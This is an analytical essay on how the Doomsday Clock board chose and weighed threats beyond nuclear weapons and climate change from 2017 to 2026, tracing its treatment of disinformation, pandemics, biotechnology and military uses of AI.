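In January 2021 the board wrote that the past year's events "might justify moving the clock closer to midnight." China was putting multiple warheads on some of its long-range missiles. Iran had cut the time it would need to build a nuclear weapon from a year to several months. The pandemic had lowered carbon dioxide emissions for 2020 by an estimated 4 to 7 percent, but they were already recovering, and greenhouse gas in the atmosphere had still reached a record level.

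In its statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the board set the election of Joe Biden against this bad news. His administration had announced that the United States would rejoin the Paris Agreement and had offered Russia a five-year extension of New START. It also wanted to return to the Iran deal. The board decided that these developments did "weigh against" the bad news but had not yet made the world safer, so it left the hand where it was.

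Biden had been president for a week. On 26 January, the day before the announcement, he and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend New START, but the Russian parliament still had to approve the extension. The board usually discusses the time in November, so its members had probably given more weight to an election result and some promises than to anything Biden had done.

This is fairly consistent with 2017, when the board also gave some weight to the words of a president who had only just taken office, and held back from a larger move because he had done little yet. The board had spent years urging Washington to keep the treaties in question, so it would have been odd to ignore a president who promised to keep them, even though a skeptic could object that the Clock was tracking American elections.

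At the first virtual announcement, Bronson said it would be "a privilege and an honor" to move the hands away from midnight, a line the Chicago Maroon had also reported from her 2020 speech. This time she added that the Bulletin hoped to do it the following year. She then asked McKinney and Rosner to reveal the Clock.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does not mention a speech by Rosner in its account of the event. Three other board members, Asha George, Solomon and Steve Fetter, presented the case on biological threats, climate and nuclear weapons, and according to the Bulletin all three had helped write the statement. Their quotations in the Bulletin's press release follow the statement almost word for word, as Rosner's had in 2018. Fetter's even keeps the board's phrase "by our estimation."

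## How did the board decide which threats to weigh besides nuclear weapons and climate change?

Between 2015 and 2021, the board moved the Clock mainly because of nuclear weapons, climate change and the way governments handled them. Starting in 2017, it also wrote every January about other dangers, from disinformation to gene editing. It never published its criteria for choosing these dangers, so readers have to infer them from how the board described each danger and what it asked governments to do.

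### How climate change got in

For most of its history the Clock was about nuclear war. The people who set it first considered climate change in 2007, according to The Walrus, a year before the split that created the present board. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had covered the subject almost thirty years earlier. In the Bulletin's *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020), Bronson recalled a 1978 cover story on whether mankind was warming the earth, to which the answer was yes.

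In its timeline of past settings, the Bulletin opens the entry for 2007 with nuclear dangers and adds that climate change "also presents a dire challenge to humanity." It opens the entry for 2015 with climate change. So there was a precedent for a secondary danger to become one of the main reasons for the Clock's time within eight years.

### Existential now, existential later, or a multiplier

The Bulletin says its subjects belong together because humans created them and so "we can control them." This criterion rules out asteroids and volcanoes, however deadly, and makes natural diseases hard to classify.

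Among human-made dangers, the board treated nuclear weapons and climate change as already existential. Its definition includes dangers that threaten modern civilization without causing extinction, so climate change qualifies more easily. The board also weighed dangers that might become existential later. In its 2017 statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it wrote that the threats from "a host of emerging technologies" were "limited at the current time" but needed monitoring. Finally, it weighed dangers that made the existential ones worse, which it called threat multipliers in 2020.

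The board applied these tests loosely. In its 2019 statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it warned that unchecked information warfare would increase "the potential for an end to civilization as we know it." That nearly matches the board's own definition of an existential threat, yet in the same statement it counted only nuclear weapons and climate change as existential threats.

The multiplier test is looser still. Almost anything that weakens governments makes nuclear weapons and climate change harder to manage, so the test explains why the board could include a danger but would be hard to use to exclude one. In its 2026 statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the board described the spread of autocracy as a "threat accelerant," although autocracy is not a technology.

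### Artificial intelligence from 2017 to 2021

The 2017 statement uses the term "artificial intelligence" only in Bronson's foreword. She listed it with biology and the cyber realm as a field that might one day pose challenges on the scale of nuclear weapons and climate change. The board itself wrote about "autonomous machine systems" and gave self-driving cars as its example of a benefit. It warned that without good regulation the risks could become existential in the coming decades, and it was most worried about weapons that decide to kill without human input. The phrase "limited at the current time" referred to emerging technologies in general, not to AI alone.

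The board repeated that warning in its 2018 statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It added that monitoring was no longer enough and that leaders needed better ways to jointly manage new technologies. It again named autonomous weapons but did not use the term AI.

In 2019 the board did use the term, writing that AI was progressing at a "rapid and largely unmanaged pace" and would have growing military, economic and social effects. It was still particularly concerned about autonomous weapons, but it also wanted an international system to encourage the benefits of AI and limit the harm.

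The board was more specific in 2020, when it noted that armed forces were now using AI in command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. It added that people can hack and manipulate such systems. Because of AI's "known shortcomings," it wrote, nuclear command and control must "remain firmly in the hands of human decision makers." In this argument AI is a multiplier, because it is dangerous largely due to the existence of nuclear weapons, though the board did not call it one.

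In its 2021 statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the board did not mention AI, which it had included a year earlier. Its closest reference was to "next-generation warfare," which it listed with more virulent pandemics among dangers that could threaten civilization in the near future. The board did not suggest that AI had become safer. In the part of the statement where AI used to appear, it wrote instead about the pandemic and the false information that came with it.

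Each statement also recommends steps for governments, and these are a good guide to the board's priorities. In 2017 the board asked countries to create institutions to deal with catastrophic misuse of new technologies. In 2018 it repeated the request and named autonomous weapons and synthetic biology. It then dropped the request, even as its warnings about AI became sharper. None of the six steps in 2019 or the five in 2020 was specific to AI.

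The omission in 2020 is especially odd because the board recommended that year that the United States and Russia begin talks on cyber warfare, missile defenses, weapons in space and hypersonic technology. It could have added AI in nuclear command to that list, but it mentioned the issue only in the body of the statement. In 2021 the board recommended sixteen steps, including two on biological risks and one on disinformation, but still none on AI.

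The board may have found it easier to make demands where there were already agreements or institutions to save or strengthen. It could ask governments to extend New START, rejoin the Iran deal or work through the World Health Organization, while AI had no comparable treaty or agency. But the board had asked for new institutions in 2017 and 2018, so this can't be the whole explanation. More likely, AI was not yet one of its main concerns.

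### Information warfare and COVID-19

Information warfare rose much faster among the board's concerns. In 2017 the board already cited Russian interference in the American election as one reason the world had become more dangerous. Bronson's foreword gives a better example of how false information can make another threat worse. A Pakistani minister had publicly invoked his country's nuclear weapons in response to a made-up news story about Israel.

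By 2019 information warfare had moved into the first paragraph of the board's statement. The board accepted that propaganda is old, but argued that a large enough change in quantity amounts to a change in kind. The internet lets a government reach huge foreign audiences cheaply and anonymously, and tailor messages to the existing prejudices of small groups. If citizens stop agreeing on basic facts, their governments can't agree on what to do about nuclear weapons or the climate. In 2020 the board added deepfakes (fabricated audio and video recordings) and called information warfare a threat multiplier in the statement's opening sentence.

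The last step of this argument has the least support. The board did not try to estimate how much disinformation had held back climate policy or arms control, compared with causes such as commercial interests or ordinary rivalry between states. It had better evidence of harm in 2021, after people had promoted false cures for COVID-19 and turned masks into a political cause, and lies about a stolen election had led to the riot at the US Capitol. These cases show that online falsehoods can lead to deaths and disrupt a government, but a nuclear war caused by disinformation was still hypothetical.

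COVID-19 did not meet the board's standard for an existential threat. It had killed 1.7 million people in 2020, but the board wrote that it "will not obliterate civilization" and expected it to recede. Information warfare had far fewer direct victims, but it could lead the statement because it weakened humanity's ability to deal with other dangers.

The board used the pandemic as evidence that governments were unprepared. Most countries had been short of protective equipment, hospital beds or reliable supplies of medicine, and the board thought "bad actors have surely taken notice." It also feared that states might hide biological weapons research in programs meant to prepare for natural outbreaks. These are better reasons to worry about a worse pandemic or a biological attack than about nuclear war.

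The board had used gene editing in a similar way. It called the editing of a human genome in China the "signal event of 2018" in this field because the experiment showed how weak the restraints on researchers were, though nobody thought the experiment itself threatened civilization. The more direct danger was that someone might use gene-editing tools such as Crispr to make biological weapons.

The board weighed cyber sabotage and hypersonic weapons because both could lead to nuclear war. In 2019 it warned that an attack on computer networks controlling banks or power supplies could be severe enough to provoke a military response, possibly a nuclear one. Hypersonic weapons fly so fast that the country under attack has little time to respond, and it may not know whether they carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The board discussed these weapons under disruptive technologies in 2020 and mostly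 under nuclear weapons in 2021, so its headings were not strict categories.

### How the members shaped the list

The board tended to write in most detail about the subjects its members knew. Herb Lin's biography in 2017 and 2018 listed his interest as offensive operations in cyberspace. By January 2019, when information warfare reached the top of the statement, the biography also described him as particularly knowledgeable about information warfare and influence operations. Lin may have persuaded his colleagues that the subject mattered, or events may have drawn the whole board to it.

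Suzet McKinney was on the board by January 2017, three years before the COVID-19 pandemic. She had run emergency preparedness for Chicago's public health department and had advised on biological terrorism.

Two more specialists had joined by January 2020. Asha George, a former Army intelligence officer, ran the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Robert Latiff had written *Future War*, a book about how technology will change combat. In its 2020 statement, the board discussed AI in military command and warned of a trend toward "highly automated, high-speed warfare." Latiff is the most likely person to have raised this, though Lin could have too.

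After they joined, four of the seventeen regular members worked mainly on cyber operations, public health, biodefense or military technology. None of the biographies printed in 2020 or 2021 describes an AI specialist. The members' expertise probably explains why the board repeatedly discussed autonomous weapons and military command, which its security experts could judge, but wrote almost nothing about whether developers could control more capable AI systems. It came closest in 2020, with a passing reference to "marginally controlled AI development."

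The biographies in the January 2021 statement also list Rosner as chair and as a member of the Governing Board. They are better evidence than the photo caption that left out his title, so the last date on which he almost certainly held the post is 27 January 2021 rather than October 2019.

Rosner made no known public comment on AI during these years, only brief remarks on cyberthreats in 2018 and information warfare in 2019.

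The passage closest to Rosner's expertise is about nuclear power, which the board gave its own section in 2017. The board calculated that the world would have to triple its nuclear capacity within 50 years to achieve just 6 percent of the needed cuts in greenhouse gases, and it stressed the problem of nuclear waste. Rosner worked on these questions, but so did Rod Ewing, and there is no evidence of who wrote what. The section did not return in 2018.

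### Does a longer list blur the Clock?

A Clock that covers only nuclear danger is fairly easy to read. Once it also covers climate change, disinformation and new technologies, people cannot tell from a single time which danger has grown. If the risk of nuclear war fell while biological risks rose, the hand might not move, and the public would not learn about either change.

Bronson defended the wider scope in her 2017 foreword. She wrote that in 1947 only one technology could destroy the planet, but that the founders "would not be surprised" that the list had grown. Eugene Rabinowitch had said that one purpose of the Bulletin was to respond to the "Pandora's box of modern science," and nuclear weapons were only the first thing to come out of it.

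This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the board has abandoned the Clock's original purpose, but it does not make the time easier to interpret. The multiplier argument does more to justify a single clock, because dangers that affect one another are hard to separate. AI in a nuclear command system, for example, would belong on both an AI clock and a nuclear one.

In Rosner's time, weighing the other threats was a smaller problem than their number suggests. In 2020 the board still called nuclear weapons and climate change its "major areas of concern," and it never moved the hand during those years because of AI or biology alone. The statements discuss each group of dangers separately, so readers of the full text can see what worried the board, but not how much each danger counted toward the time.

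### AI in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, when it moved the Clock to 89 seconds to midnight, the board wrote much more about AI in its statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It acknowledged the public debate about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could threaten humanity's existence. It called the idea that they could do so on their own "highly speculative," but expected the dangers to grow with each new generation of models.

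The board reasoned that AI can physically harm people only through a device that acts on the world or through human decisions. This is true but not very reassuring, because militaries were already connecting AI to weapons, and anyone who follows a chatbot's advice is making such a decision.

The board was more confident about particular uses of AI. Armed forces had used it to help choose targets in Ukraine and the Middle East, and Russia was planning to put it into nuclear command and control. AI had also made it more likely that terrorists or governments could design biological weapons with no existing countermeasures, and it was making disinformation easier to spread and harder to detect. The board welcomed the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI as first steps toward regulation.

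A year later, when the board set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the opening paragraph of its statement listed "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among "apocalyptic dangers," after nuclear war and climate change. The statement no longer used the words "highly speculative," but the board did not claim that AI could end civilization by itself. It criticized the Trump administration for revoking Biden's order.

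In 2021 the board went further on nuclear command than it had in 2020, when it asked that humans stay in charge. It warned that relying too heavily on systems nobody can see into could be dangerous "even if a human is always in the decision loop." A president who makes the final choice but knows only what an AI system has selected and summarized may not have much control.

The board's recommendations on AI had lagged behind its warnings, but in 2026 two of its four main steps concerned AI. The board asked governments to reduce the chance that people would use AI to create biological threats, and it asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command. By then, the board's treatment of AI had developed much as its treatment of climate change did after 2007.

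No public account exists of the board's deliberations for the January 2027 setting, but two people closely associated with it spoke about AI in the autumn of 2026. On 2 October the Bulletin published *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, in which the psychologist Paul Slovic and Herb Lin argue that existing AI systems could start one by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information during a crisis.

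A week earlier Daniel Holz, the board's chair and the founding director of the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, had called AI an extremely urgent threat in remarks to an American outlet. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026). Holz's reported comparison was a little milder than the headline's description of AI as the atomic bomb of this era. He said AI is a new and extraordinarily powerful technology, as the power of the atom once was. When the interviewer mentioned an estimated chance of about 10 percent that AI causes human extinction, Holz did not endorse the number but was glad that the world could finally discuss such risks.

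Lin and Holz were giving their own views, and they emphasized different dangers. Lin worries about AI making nuclear war more likely, a risk the board has warned about since 2020. Holz was willing to discuss AI as a cause of extinction in its own right, a possibility the board he chairs had called highly speculative less than two years before.
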